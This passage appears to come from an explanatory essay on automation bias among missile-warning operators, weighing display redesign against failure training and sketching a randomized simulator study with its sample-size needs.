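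The evidence for removing the recommendation from a warning display is also mixed. Some of the most automated aids have made people check more, perhaps because they knew that the machine would act on its own unless they stopped it. In Manzey and colleagues' own experiment, automation bias did not depend on how much the aid did. Removing the recommendation may help, but the operator could trust a wrong description of the evidence as readily as a wrong recommendation.

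A design change has the advantage of reaching everyone on every shift, including new operators who have not finished training and tired ones who have forgotten it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs encourage people to engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Operators still need skill to do this. A display can put radar data next to satellite data, but the operator has to know that an empty radar screen means little in the first minutes of an attack and a great deal later.

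A service could compare these methods by randomly assigning operators to failure training, a judgment-first display, both or neither. Several months later, it could test them in a simulator with a mix of simulated attacks and false alarms. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in errors from 20% to 5%, it would need about 75 people in each group if each faced a single false alarm. Missile warning is a small profession, so 300 operators may be too many to spare. Giving each person several false alarms would reduce the number of operators needed, but after the first one they would expect another.
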